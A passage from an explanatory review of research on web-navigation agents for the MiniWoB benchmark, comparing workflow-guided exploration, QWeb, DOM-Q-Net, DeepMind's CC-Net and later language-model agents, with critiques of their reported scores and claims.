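| social-media-all (new) | Act on every matching post | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| email-inbox | Forward, reply to or delete an email | 4 | 43 | 3 | 99 |
| email-inbox-nl (new) | The same, from everyday language | 4 | 28 | 0 | 93 |

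On average, the workflow-guided agent scored 42 percentage points higher than the one trained by cloning and reinforcement learning. The largest gap on the checkbox tasks was with up to 12 boxes to tick, where the workflow-guided agent scored 84% and the cloned agent 0%. The cloned agent tended to click "Submit" before ticking all the boxes. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because every demonstration includes a click on "Submit", while the boxes differ from one to the next, so "Submit" is the easiest thing to learn. The cloned agent also sometimes got stuck ticking and unticking the same box.

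DOMNet could learn from a workflow policy that rarely succeeded, as long as it succeeded often enough to fill the buffer. On multi-layout, the policy alone succeeded in only 9% of episodes because it couldn't respond to changes in layout, but DOMNet reached 100%. On email-inbox, the policy succeeded in 3% of episodes and DOMNet in 99%.

On social-media-all, it apparently didn't happen often enough. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the large checkbox task is a step longer. A likelier reason is that the checkbox instruction names each box, so a workflow can have a separate step for each name. In social-media-all, the instruction doesn't distinguish one matching post from another. If there are six, and a blind policy picks one of the six at random each time, its chance of acting on each exactly once in six clicks is 6!/6⁶, or about 1.5%, even if it makes no other mistakes. Later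 agents managed this task. *AdaPlanner* (2023), for instance, reports 100% for its language-model agent. (Its table gives 1% for workflow-guided exploration, but in the original table this is the score of the cloned agent.)

Workflow-guided exploration also didn't help with click-checkboxes-transfer, where both agents scored 64%. This is the only task in the table where the number of targets deliberately differs between training and testing. A single result is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent trained with workflows handles unfamiliar situations better.

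DOMNet reached 93% on email-inbox-nl with the help of extra information during training. DOMNet itself saw only the everyday sentence, and it was tested on sentences it had not seen before. But the workflow policy, which found successful episodes for DOMNet's training, also received each instruction as a list of fields, because the constraint language couldn't handle ordinary sentences. Using the method on free-form requests would require supplying those fields for the training episodes or extending the constraint language.

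### The "100x" claim

Liu and colleagues claimed that workflow-guided exploration improved sample efficiency by more than 100 times over behavioural cloning, counting each human demonstration as a sample. They compared a workflow-guided agent given 10 demonstrations with agents trained by behavioural cloning on 10, 100, 300 and 1,000 demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. More demonstrations helped the cloned agents, but even with 1,000 they did much worse than the workflow-guided agent on every task compared.

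The comparison therefore supports "more than 100 times" for those tasks, and the real factor could be much higher because the cloned agent never caught up. But Liu and colleagues picked several of the hardest tasks for the comparison. The project page from Stanford's language-processing group shows five: the social-media task, entering a time, two of the new checkbox tasks and the email task in everyday language. On multi-layout, cloning 10 demonstrations already gave 99%, so there was hardly any room for improvement.

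The claim also leaves out the agent's own practice. A workflow-guided agent needs few recordings but still has to run many episodes, which is easy on a MiniWoB page but could be expensive or harmful on a live website. Cloning might be the better choice when practice is expensive and human labor costs little. DeepMind later used cloning to train an agent called CC-Net on 2.4 million demonstrations, which required about 6,300 hours of human work according to *CAAP* (2024).

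### The Alaska Airlines form

The most realistic test was the copy of the Alaska Airlines form. One demonstration was enough for an average reward of 0.97, compared with 0.57 in 2017. The form had four values to enter, so if the agent always filled in the required fields, 0.97 corresponds to one wrong value in about every eight searches.

They then made the form harder by also requiring the agent to choose between a one-way and a return flight, set the number of passengers with plus and minus buttons, and pick a class of seat from a section that was hidden until it clicked on the heading. With 10 demonstrations, the average reward was 0.86, or almost one wrong value per search across the seven fields. Because the reward gives partial credit, the average doesn't show whether the agent made a small mistake in nearly every search or got a few searches badly wrong, a difference that would matter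 to a customer.

Even so, 0.86 is a strong result for a form on which a random agent would almost never earn any reward. Liu and colleagues concluded that their method could handle long tasks on real-world websites. The result is good evidence that it can fill in the form itself, but they tested only one site, with a frozen date and without the airline's server.

The Alaska result is also evidence that the method transfers, since the same technique worked on small artificial pages and on a page designed for customers. But the researchers trained a new agent on the airline's form, with new demonstrations, rather than reusing one from the email task. Some of what this agent learned was specific to the site. Its workflow selects elements of the class "text-input-pad", a name chosen by the airline's designers that would probably match nothing on another airline's site.

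### Which tasks the method could attempt

Liu and colleagues tested 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks. They kept those that an agent can do by clicking on page elements and typing text copied from the goal. This excluded tasks that require dragging, drawing or working out what to type, such as the answer to an algebra problem. The choice is reasonable for a study of exploration, but an average over these 40 tasks is not comparable with the 2017 average over all 100. An agent that can only copy text could also forward Bob's email but not compose an answer to it.

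Selecting elements directly also makes the tasks easier than they are with a mouse. The 2017 agent had to choose a grid position that fell on the button, while DOMNet picks the button from a list of perhaps 10 to 50 elements and the software clicks on it.

Some of the 40 tasks remained unsolved. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*, the 2022 paper on CC-Net, lists workflow-guided exploration at 0% for choosing a date and for booking a flight on MiniWoB's own mock site, and at 16% for choosing from a drop-down list. However, its figures for older results are not always reliable. For the large checkbox task, it gives 68% for cloning followed by reinforcement learning, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 0%.

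Another objection, made by Jia, Kiros and Ba (2019) in *DOM-Q-NET*, is that the method requires sets of allowed actions "hand-crafted with expert knowledge in HTML". This is partly right. The program derived the constraints for each task from demonstrations, so nobody had to write them by hand. But Liu and colleagues wrote the constraint language, and they used knowledge of how people design web pages when they chose conditions such as "within 30 pixels" and "in the same row".

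A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can now supply some of this knowledge. In *Cracking the Code of Action*, Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a program for each task that looks at a screenshot and returns the actions worth considering. For a page with tabs, it returns a click on each tab, and the agent learns which one the instruction requires. They report that this made their reinforcement-learning agent more than ten times as sample-efficient early in training on 23 mouse-only tasks. They mostly chose tasks for which GPT-4o had written good programs.

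Their agent can never take an action that the program leaves out, so if the program misses the right button, the agent cannot complete the task. Workflow-guided exploration is safer because its constraints apply only to the exploration policy, and DOMNet can still discover actions that they rule out.

### QWeb: easier versions of the task

Two groups soon matched or beat these results without human demonstrations. Both used *Q-learning*, in which a network estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Both still restricted the agent to clicking on elements and copying text from the instruction.

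In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) called their network QWeb. Their main idea was to give the agent easier versions of the task first. In one variant, a program with access to the correct answers fills in most of the form, and the agent finishes it. The program fills in less as training goes on, until the agent starts from an empty form. In another variant, the agent begins with an instruction to fill in just one field.

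They also gave partial rewards for progress. If the form has three fields and the agent enters the right date, it is a third closer to finishing and gets a reward immediately. They also compared the words in the instruction directly with those on the page, so the network didn't have to learn from scratch that "LON" in the instruction means the same as "LON" on the page.

With the partial rewards and the word comparison, QWeb reached 100% on social-media-all, where workflow-guided exploration had scored 0%. Gur and colleagues could not train a successful agent on this task without both. They also tested a flight-booking form with more than 700 airports and about 14 million possible instructions. The basic QWeb agent never succeeded on this form and learned to click "Submit" immediately. This makes sense because each step carried a small penalty, so an agent that was going to fail anyway would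 lose the least by failing at once. With the word comparison and either kind of easier task, QWeb succeeded more than 90% of the time, and with the word comparison and partial rewards it solved the form completely.

For QWeb, Gur and colleagues used only the first page of MiniWoB's book-flight task, the search form. In the full task, the agent also has to pick a flight from the results. The 100% listed for QWeb on book-flight in the 2022 CC-Net table is for the shorter version.

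The agent trained without demonstrations, but it was less independent than that suggests. The researchers had to know what the finished form should look like to give partial rewards, and they needed a program that could already do the task to fill in part of the form. Both are easy to get on a MiniWoB page because its code contains the answer, but on a live website ten recorded demonstrations might well be easier to get.

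Gur and colleagues tried to do without such a program by generating instructions from completed forms. A simple program fills in the form at random, and a second network works out an instruction that matches the result. If the form shows a flight from WTK to LON, the instruction is to book that flight. QWeb then practises on the instruction, with partial rewards for getting closer to the form that the program filled in. The second network got 96% of the instructions entirely right, and QWeb reached 99% on the real task. This is a clever way to produce practice material, but the second network still had to learn from pairs of instructions and correctly completed forms.

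Demonstrations also reduced the amount of training needed. On several easy tasks, Gur and colleagues found that the workflow-guided agent needed fewer than 1,000 training steps on average, while QWeb needed more than 3,000. On click-pie, which uses a pie-shaped menu, the workflow-guided agent reached 52% after 13,000 steps. QWeb took 31,000 steps to reach the same level, but reached 100% after 175,000.

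### DOM-Q-Net: a network shaped like the page

Jia and colleagues gave their agent neither demonstrations nor partial rewards. It received a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. They instead changed the network. Their DOM-Q-Net has the same structure as the DOM, and each element passes information to its neighbours in the tree, usually three times, so that a checkbox's representation includes information about its label. When the researchers removed this exchange, the agent failed at ticking checkboxes because it could not tell them apart.

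They also split each decision into three parts: which element to use, which word from the instruction to type, and whether to click or type. The network scores each part separately and adds up the scores:

Q(s, a) = Q(s, a_dom) + Q(s, a_token) + Q(s, a_mode)

A page with 60 elements and an instruction of 18 words gives 1,080 combinations of element and word. Scoring the elements and words separately requires only 78 scores. But the formula treats the two choices as independent, even though the right word to type depends on the box. This seems to have done little harm on MiniWoB, where the agent sees the updated page after each step and can choose again.

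Jia and colleagues tested 23 tasks and reached 100% on nearly all of them, in some cases after adding a mechanism that focuses the network on the parts of the page relevant to the instruction. Earlier agents had failed to learn one of these tasks, choosing a date, even with demonstrations, so the difficulty of that task was not due to a lack of human examples.

Jia and colleagues' agent could not learn the full email-inbox task, which they explain has no simple instances to start learning from. In the date task, an agent can presumably succeed by chance when the requested date is in the month already displayed, and then learn to handle the other months. The workflow-guided agent had scored 99% on email-inbox with 10 demonstrations, so demonstrations were most useful where an agent could not get its first success by chance. Jia and colleagues did not test the longer social-media or checkbox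 tasks from MiniWoB++, which would have been a harder test of learning without demonstrations.

They also trained one agent on several tasks at once. For nine tasks, this took about 63,000 steps, while nine separate agents needed 127,000 in total. When they added two harder tasks, the totals were 319,000 and 477,000, so the saving fell from about a half to a third. Learning one task evidently helped the agent with others, which is closer to transfer than anything in the study by Liu and colleagues. But the researchers tested the agent only on tasks it had trained on.

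## DeepMind's agent trained on 2.4 million demonstrations

The studies that followed World of Bits each added something to its combination of cloning and reinforcement learning, such as workflows, easier versions of the task or a network structured like the page. They also let the agent pick page elements directly instead of moving a mouse. But Shi and colleagues may have given the original method too few demonstrations to work on web pages. In *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022), Peter Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind went back to mouse and keyboard, collected several hundred times as much human data, and tried again.

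DeepMind's agent, CC-Net, matched the average human score over all 104 tasks of MiniWoB++. The researchers concluded that the main thing missing in 2017 had been "simply the size of the human trajectory dataset" (a trajectory is the record of one episode). The average score is a strong result, but their explanation is harder to establish because the network, its inputs and the training procedure had also changed.

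### 6,300 hours of clicking

Humphreys and colleagues recruited 77 people through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them by the hour. Together they recorded over 2.4 million demonstrations in about 6,300 hours, or some 82 hours each. The 2017 collection took about 17 hours, which gives a ratio of

6,300 / 17 ≈ 371

and the researchers round this to 400. On average, each task got about 60 hours of demonstrations, compared with ten minutes in 2017.

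The number of recordings grew by a smaller factor. Liu and colleagues estimated that the 2017 set had 200 demonstrations per task, which comes to about 20,000, so the new set is about 120 times as large. Its recordings are also longer, at around nine seconds each instead of three. In the conference slides for *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*, the team reports about 1,000 times more demonstrations than in previous studies, which doesn't match either ratio.

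The agent used the same controls as the people who recorded the demonstrations. The usual MiniWoB++ software operates the browser through Selenium, which handles dragging poorly, so the DeepMind team wrote an environment that sends mouse and keyboard events through X11, a standard display system on Linux. The agent can therefore copy a person who highlights a word and drags it into a text box, an action unavailable to agents that can only choose an element and type into it.

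Participants improved with practice, and a few tasks required knowledge that most of them lacked, such as Unix commands. The team therefore discarded the roughly 5% of episodes that ended with a reward below 0.5. It also cut steps in which the person did nothing, up to ten in a row. The team trained the agent on about 2.2 million episodes and used the other 310,000 to check how well it predicted human actions it had not seen.

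### How CC-Net chooses an action

About twice a second, CC-Net receives a small colour image of the screen, the instruction, and a list of the page's DOM elements with their text, position and state (whether a box is ticked, for example). It also receives the strings that the task requires it to enter, such as "Alice", which the researchers call task fields. It then goes through these steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of 14 × 11 = 154 vectors. Each is a list of numbers that describes one part of the screen.
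2. A small transformer turns each piece of text into a vector. A *transformer* is a network that weighs how relevant each item of its input is to the others.
3. A larger transformer with eight layers combines the image and text vectors. It can connect the word "Submit" in the instruction with the DOM element that has this text, and with the place on the screen where the button appears.
4. The result goes into an *LSTM*, a type of network with a memory that carries over from one step to the next, along with the agent's previous action.
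5. The network picks one of ten types of action: doing nothing, seven mouse actions, pressing a key, or entering a task field. If the type requires it, the network also picks a cursor position, a key or a field.

The cursor can go to 51 × 51 = 2,601 positions, each covering about three by four pixels. The network picks the column first, then a row given that column.

To enter "Alice" in an address box, for example, the agent takes three actions. It moves the cursor to the box, clicks, and enters the task field "Alice". Typing the name letter by letter would replace the last action with five key presses.

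CC-Net has a vocabulary of 370 words and no pretrained language model. It assigns any word outside that vocabulary to one of 1,000 slots by a fixed formula. Two unfamiliar words occasionally share a slot, and the network can't distinguish them. This works for small pages with scripted instructions, but it is a very limited way to read ordinary web pages.

### Cloning and practice at the same time

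Shi and colleagues cloned first and switched to reinforcement learning afterwards. After such a switch, nothing keeps the agent close to the demonstrations, and it may lose useful behaviour before it has found enough rewards to replace it. Humphreys and colleagues ran both kinds of training together from the start, minimising the sum of two losses:

L = L_BC + L_RL

The cloning loss, L_BC, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the action the person took. For a mouse movement, this probability is a product:

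p(action) = p(move) × p(column) × p(row | column)

If the three factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.27 and the loss is about 1.3. Training raises the probability of what the person did, so the loss falls towards zero.

The other loss, L_RL, is computed from the agent's own attempts at the tasks. The team used V-MPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while limiting how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, so a success ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its full value. This gives the agent some incentive to finish quickly, although the reported scores ignore time.

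Both losses have a weight of 1, but one may still influence training more if it is much larger or changes faster. The researchers also saw early signs that cloning first could make training more efficient, so weighting the losses equally from the start may not have been the best choice.

Neither cloning nor reinforcement learning did nearly as well alone. The listed scores for cloning alone average about 0.30 over all the tasks, where 1 is perfect. On the flight-booking task, cloning alone scored 0.00 and the combination scored 0.87. Because the 0.00 is rounded, the cloned agent may still have succeeded occasionally, and an agent that practises for millions of episodes needs only a few successes to start learning. The demonstrations probably helped here much as they did in workflow-guided exploration, by getting the agent to its first rewards.

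### What "human-level" covers

People and CC-Net both average about 0.935 across the scores listed for each task. Both score close to 1 on most tasks, so the average gives little information about the tasks where they differ. The table shows some of these, along with two where CC-Net matched people.

| Task | What the agent has to do | People | CC-Net | Cloning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simon-says | Repeat a sequence of button presses | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
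| terminal | Find and delete a file using Unix commands | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| text-transform | Type out a captcha | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| click-scroll-list | Select items in a scrolling list | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| copy-paste-2 | Copy text from one box to another | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| social-media-all | Act on every matching post | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| book-flight | Search for a flight and choose one | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
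| search-engine | Find a particular search result | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| click-checkboxes-soft | Tick boxes described by synonyms | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| moving-items | Click on items as they move | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

CC-Net failed completely on simon-says and terminal. In simon-says, the page presents a random sequence of buttons and the agent has to repeat it. At two observations a second, the agent often misses at least one button, so this failure may have more to do with its observation rate than with its memory. Humphreys and colleagues could not explain the failure on terminal, because the agent manages other tasks that require individual key presses. Most human participants had never used a Unix terminal, but they learned the task after some training.

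People scored only 0.18 on moving-items, most likely because their mouse movements reached the browser over a network with a delay. Somebody sitting at the machine would presumably do much better. Leaving out this task raises the human average to about 0.94 and puts people ahead by half a percentage point. Also leaving out the two tasks on which CC-Net scored zero puts the agent ahead by about one point. "Human-level mean" is a fair description in all these cases, but which side leads depends on three of the 104 tasks.

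The human scores also came from crowdworkers who improved with practice, so someone with long experience of the tasks might well score closer to 1 on most of them. CC-Net did better than the crowdworkers at tic-tac-toe, but it scored at least 0.10 below them on about a dozen tasks, including several that resemble ordinary computer use, such as copying and pasting or choosing from a long list.

Humphreys and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, and they tuned the settings by hand from a limited number of experiments. Reinforcement learning can give different results with different random seeds, so small differences between conditions mean very little, and the results for individual tasks are noisy. A difference as large as 0.94 against 0.30 is unlikely to be due to chance. Independent replication would help, but *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control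 with Structured Reflection* (2023) notes that there was no public source for how CC-Net represented the screen.

### One agent for all 104 tasks

The team trained one agent on all the tasks and, for comparison, a separate agent on each. When the two had seen the same number of frames of a task, the joint agent did much better. Jia and colleagues had found a similar benefit from joint training on nine tasks.

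An agent that has learned to read the instruction, move the cursor to a button and click it, or type in a box in one task doesn't have to relearn that skill in the next. With a hundred tasks, nearly every basic action appears in many of them, so a success on an easy page can help the agent get its first reward on a harder one.

The comparison favours joint training in one respect. If each of 104 separate agents sees a million frames, the joint agent sees a million frames of every task, so its single network trains on 104 million. This is the right comparison if frames of each task are scarce, as they would be for a real website. It also shows that the tasks have something in common, since otherwise training on the other 103 would not help and might even hurt. However, the researchers tested the joint agent only on tasks it had practised, and held none back to see how it would handle a new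 one.

### Could the agent have memorised the tasks?

With over 20,000 demonstrations per task, the agent might have scored well just by memorising the right answers. Humphreys and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the tasks have vastly more possible variants than demonstrations. The flight-booking task alone has over 1.9 billion variants, so 21,000 demonstrations, the average per task, would cover at most about 0.001% of them. Details such as the cursor's starting position also vary. They also argue that because training on the tasks together improved the agent's performance, it must have learned something more general, since memorising the answers to one task would not help with another.

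This is a convincing argument that the agent isn't relying on stored answers, at least for the larger tasks. It can't have stored the solution for each combination of airports and dates, so it must be using the instruction. Some of the simplest pages have few variants, but those would be a poor basis for a claim about general ability.

Many variants of a task can still differ only in ways that don't matter. Ten thousand pairs of cities and 365 dates make 3.65 million different bookings, all made on the same form. An agent could memorise that the departure box is at the top and the search button is at the bottom, and get every booking right without being able to find either on another airline's page. The gain from joint training makes it less likely that DeepMind's agent only memorised layouts, but it doesn't show how much of what the agent learned was of this kind.

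Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *From Pixels to UI Actions*, came closer to testing this. They used DeepMind's demonstrations to train a different agent, which sees only the screen and starts from a network already trained to reconstruct simplified page code from screenshots. They left nine tasks out of the training set, choosing ones whose actions and elements the agent could reasonably be expected to recognise from the other 50. After cloning, the agent scored 28.3 out of 100 on those nine tasks, compared with 65.5 when it had trained on them as well. Without the earlier training on screenshots, it scored 7.6 and 11.0 respectively.

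So some of the skill carried over, but the score fell by more than half even on new pages from the same collection, with the same size and general style. CC-Net might have done better or worse, since it had the DOM and reinforcement learning but no earlier training on web pages. Unfamiliar websites would be a harder test than these nine tasks, and Humphreys and colleagues' reply about the number of variants doesn't address that.

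### Was data the missing factor?

The best evidence for the team's explanation comes from training CC-Net on smaller portions of the demonstrations. With a thousandth of them, about six hours' worth, the agent quickly overfitted and did not do significantly better than an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone. Performance rose as the team added data and was still rising with the full set.

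Unlike a comparison with the 2017 agent, this experiment varies the amount of data while keeping the network and interface the same. The 17 hours of demonstrations from 2017 would be about 1/370 of the new set, near the lower end of the range tested. Even with CC-Net, Shi and colleagues would probably not have got very far with their demonstrations.

The results at the lower end don't establish how many demonstrations web agents need in general. A thousandth of the training set is about 21 demonstrations per task, but workflow-guided exploration got good results on many tasks with ten. It also beat CC-Net at ticking up to 12 boxes, by 84% to 71%, although CC-Net had the harder job of operating a mouse.

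To slow overfitting on smaller sets of demonstrations, the team also scaled the weight of the cloning loss with the square root of the set's size. With a thousandth of the data, the loss had about 3% of its normal weight. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that another method might make better use of a small set, such as cloning an agent until it starts to overfit and then penalising it for departing from that behaviour during reinforcement learning.

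Much else changed between 2017 and 2022. The 2017 network got an image and a map of matching words, while CC-Net also reads the text of each DOM element, and its performance drops by 75% without that text. CC-Net has a memory and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it learns from demonstrations and reinforcement at the same time instead of one after the other. It can also enter a whole string in one action, which makes exploration much easier because random key presses almost never spell a name, while a random choice among four task fields is right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues had already found that such changes matter when DOMNet, trained by the 2017 method, beat the 2017 agent on most tasks with fewer demonstrations.

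Measuring how much of CC-Net's success was due to data would require training the 2017 network on the 2.4 million demonstrations, and Humphreys and colleagues do not report such a run. Their experiment does show that the demonstrations account for CC-Net's gain over its own version trained without them. Any gain by that version over the 2017 agent must have some other cause.

Cloning alone was still not enough with hundreds of times more data, which also counts against the view that data was nearly everything. After cloning, the 2017 agent reached 24.8% of the human success rate, and CC-Net scored about 0.30 with 370 times the hours of demonstrations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2017 agent took 12 actions a second and owed much of its score to lucky clicks, while CC-Net acts about twice a second and has fewer chances to be lucky. The extra data did make reinforcement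 learning work where it had previously got stuck.

Shaw and colleagues' results suggest that CC-Net didn't learn all it could from the recordings either. They started with about 1.3 million of the demonstrations, on 59 tasks, and could convert roughly a million of them for their own agent. After cloning, their agent averaged 66.5 on these tasks, compared with 38.7 for CC-Net after cloning alone, even though CC-Net could read the DOM. Without its earlier training on screenshots, their agent averaged only 17.1 with the same demonstrations, a drop of almost 50 points. Some of their agent's lead over CC-Net may come from an easier environment, which waits for the agent to act.

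Other groups soon needed far fewer examples because they started with language models, which had already learned what a "Forward" button is for. Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, report that fine-tuned language models completed 50% more MiniWoB tasks than the best earlier supervised model, using 192 times less data. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, reached 61.1% on 56 tasks with 2,800 episodes produced by a language-model agent rather than people. They list CC-Net at 32.0% after cloning on all 2.4 million demonstrations. Part of the difference comes from an easier set of actions, since their agent picks elements by number and doesn't have to aim a mouse. These results make it hard to argue that the number of demonstrations was the main obstacle for web agents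 in general, though they don't count against the DeepMind experiment, which tested whether the plain recipe could work at all.

I would put the data claim more narrowly than Humphreys and colleagues do.

The simple method needed both a great many demonstrations and reinforcement learning when the network had no prior training on language or web pages.

Humphreys and colleagues defend the expense on the grounds that data collection is a one-time cost and that research into more economical algorithms can easily cost more. This is reasonable for a fixed set of 104 tasks. New tasks on a new website could require more recordings, at 60 hours per task if nothing carried over. The agent would also need somewhere to practise. The team compared agents trained on different amounts of data after two billion frames of training, which at two frames a second would take more than 30 years on a single copy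 of the browser. MiniWoB allows this much practice because its pages are free to run and score each attempt automatically. Live sites usually provide no reward signal, and as Furuta and colleagues point out, a few wrong passwords can get an account frozen.

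## Language-model agents and how many tasks they solved

CC-Net had to learn from recordings and rewards even that the word "Username" belongs to the box next to it. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including many web pages and computer programs. That text includes many login forms, calendars and inboxes, so the model has already been trained on similar material before it is given a MiniWoB page.

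This removes most of the exploration problem. A model that picks the right action 90% of the time completes a four-step task in about 66% of episodes (0.9⁴) without any training on that task. Researchers still need the reward to measure success, but the agent no longer has to find it by chance in order to learn.

The first agents of this kind still needed training. WebN-T5, which Gur, Nachum and colleagues fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations, had an average success rate of 48.4% on 56 tasks. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) replaced fine-tuning on the tasks with *in-context learning*. They put two or three demonstrations of a task into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers.

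### RCI: propose, criticise, revise

Kim, Baldi and McAleer called their method RCI, for recursive criticism and improvement. The model gives an answer, checks it for problems, and then writes a better one. In one of their examples, the model is asked for the total monthly earnings of Valerie, her brother and their mother. It correctly calculates their individual earnings as $5,000, $10,000 and $30,000, but gives the mother's $30,000 as the total. When prompted to review this answer, it identifies the omission and corrects the total to $45,000.

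For web tasks, the model receives the instruction and the page's HTML, but no image. It can click on an element or type any text, and a program carries out its commands if they match a fixed format. RCI produces each command in three stages:

1. The model writes a plan for the whole task, criticises it and writes an improved version. This happens once, at the start.
2. It takes the next step from the plan and fits it to the current page. "Click on the email from Bob" becomes a click on a particular heading in the HTML.
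3. If the program can't execute the command, the model rewrites it, up to three times. If that doesn't help, the episode counts as a failure.

The terminal task, on which CC-Net scored about zero, shows why the second stage matters. Suppose the agent has to delete a file ending in ".rb". The file's name isn't on the page at the start, so the plan can only be to list the files and then delete the one with the right ending. Once the agent lists the files, their names appear in the HTML, and the model can fill in the right one. CC-Net would have had to learn Unix commands from recordings and practice, whereas a language model's training text already contains many examples of them. RCI's published score on this task is 100%.

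Kim and colleagues removed each stage in turn and found that all three contributed about equally overall. Without the third stage, success on the simpler tasks fell by 60%, which means many of the model's mistakes on those tasks were in the form of the command rather than the choice of action. Planning helped most on long tasks, such as ticking up to 12 boxes.

The evidence for self-criticism is weaker. To test planning, the researchers removed the plan entirely, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having a plan from the benefit of criticising it. On arithmetic and common-sense problems, RCI did better than a single attempt only when the researchers stopped the loop as soon as the answer was correct. An agent on a web page doesn't have that help. Without it, the model sometimes found fault with correct answers, and RCI did no better than a single attempt on half of the tests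 and worse on the others.

A team at Samsung SDS later tested this more directly in *CAAP*. They kept RCI's software, examples and language model, but replaced its prompts with ones instructing the model to review the situation before it acts, without criticising a plan. The average on 47 tasks rose from 76.9% to 84.0%. The team says RCI did worse because it tends to change plans that were already correct and sticks to its initial plan when the page changes. RCI's results are probably due more to the language model than to the self-criticism.

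The 76.9% also casts doubt on RCI's published results, which average about 95% on the same 47 tasks. The Samsung team ran the published code unmodified and got 0% on both the terminal task and the date-entry task, where the published results were 100% and 96%. When the team asked for the complete logs, Kim and colleagues no longer had them. Chance can't explain gaps of this size. A change in the language model or the page software might, but nobody has established the cause.

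RCI's published average is 94.0% on 54 tasks (Kim and colleagues count 55). CC-Net scored slightly higher on these tasks, but it could enter ready-made strings such as "Alice", while RCI had to produce the text itself. RCI scored 6% higher than a version of CC-Net without these strings. RCI cost more to run than an agent that calls the model once per action, because every round of revision required another request.

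### AdaPlanner and WebGUM

AdaPlanner, also from 2023, has the model write its plan as a Python function. If a step fails, the model receives the error and revises the plan, so the agent can change decisions it made before seeing later pages.

AdaPlanner attempted the same tasks as RCI except for the captcha, and averaged 92.9% on them, compared with 94.3% for RCI. It scored 88% on guess-number, where the agent has to find a hidden number from feedback on its guesses, while RCI scored 20%. A program can store the feedback and repeat a step until it succeeds, which is awkward to express as a list of steps in English. AdaPlanner also did better with a login form that a popup interrupts (98% against 68%), but worse at clicking on a described shape (75% against 98%). The two agents used different language models, so not all of these differences are due to the form of the plan.

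Furuta and colleagues returned to training with WebGUM, which receives a screenshot as well as the HTML. WebGUM scored 61.1% on 56 tasks after training on 2,800 recorded episodes, and 94.2% after training on 401,000. A pretrained model therefore still benefited from training on more examples.

All three averages are within about a point of one another and close to the 93.5% that people scored on a larger set of tasks. The models are now years old, and their scores are the main reason MiniWoB has a reputation for being solved.

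### Counting the tasks nobody attempted

None of these agents attempted all the tasks. Kim and colleagues left out some tasks commonly used in earlier papers because parts of the pages had too much HTML for the model to read. The Samsung team chose 73 tasks for their agent, CAAP (context-aware action planning). They included a task only if the agent's vision software could recognise the elements, the page fitted on the small MiniWoB screen, and the task did not depend on colour. These are sensible ways to choose tasks for testing a method, but they leave out tasks that the agent would probably have failed.

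*CAAP* also compares the agents on a common set of 100 tasks, counting a task as zero if the agent has no score for it. The table gives both averages, in percent. Pix2Act is the agent that Shaw and colleagues trained to work from the screen alone.

| Agent | What it receives | Recorded examples | Tasks attempted | Average on those | Average over the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Net | DOM and image | 2.4 million | 104 | 93.6 | not given |
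| RCI | HTML | about 100 | 54 | 94.0 | 50.8 |
| AdaPlanner | HTML | about 100 | 53 | 92.9 | 49.2 |
| WebGUM | HTML and image | 401,000 | 56 | 94.2 | 52.7 |
| Pix2Act | Image | 1.3 million | 59 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| CAAP | Image | 97, plus 1,768 labelled screenshots | 73 | 94.5 | 63.3 |

RCI's average success rate of 94.0% on 54 tasks amounts to 50.8 tasks' worth of success, or 50.8% when divided by 100. WebGUM's 94.2% on 56 tasks gives 52.7%. WebGUM's lead of 1.9 points comes almost entirely from attempting two more tasks.

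On the 51 tasks that both attempted, the order reverses. RCI's listed scores average 94.1% and WebGUM's 93.6%. This difference is too small to matter, so the two seem about equally good on these tasks.

CAAP's score is 63.3%, not 69.0% (73 × 94.5%), because six of its 73 tasks are outside the common 100. Subtracting its combined score of 5.7 on those six from 69.0 gives 63.3.

The missing entry for CC-Net may be the most informative. If the 100 tasks are all among the 104 it attempted, removing the other four can lower its total by four at most:

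(104 × 93.6 − 4 × 100) / 100 = 93.3

So CC-Net would score at least 93% on the common set, about 30 points more than CAAP. By this measure, no agent in the table that started from a language model came close to CC-Net, which dates from 2022 and had no pretraining.

But counting unattempted tasks as zeros is a harsh assumption. WebGUM has no score for 44 of the 100 tasks, so its true average could be anywhere from 52.7% to 96.7%. Zero is about right for some tasks, such as dragging a box across the page, which RCI could not do because it could only click and type. But it is surely too low for the email task that only asks for a reply. RCI has no score for that version but could very likely have done it, since it scored 98% on the main email task. The averages over 100 tasks therefore show how much each team demonstrated, and they are a poor guide to how the agents would rank if all of them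 tried every task.

A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better agents from worse ones. The fifty-odd tasks that most papers reported were saturated for the agents of 2023 and 2024, and the remaining errors were concentrated in a few of them. Five of RCI's 54 tasks account for about 80% of its lost points: guess-number, counting shapes, tic-tac-toe, text boxes with suggestions, and the login popup. None of the three agents from 2023 scored above 56% on tic-tac-toe or 68% on counting shapes.

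A perfect score may be impossible because some episodes have faulty instructions, which better agents can't fix. The Samsung team found one whose entire instruction was "Thanks Bette, I'll Mauris." Such errors caused only a tiny share of CAAP's failures.

### The full suite in 2026

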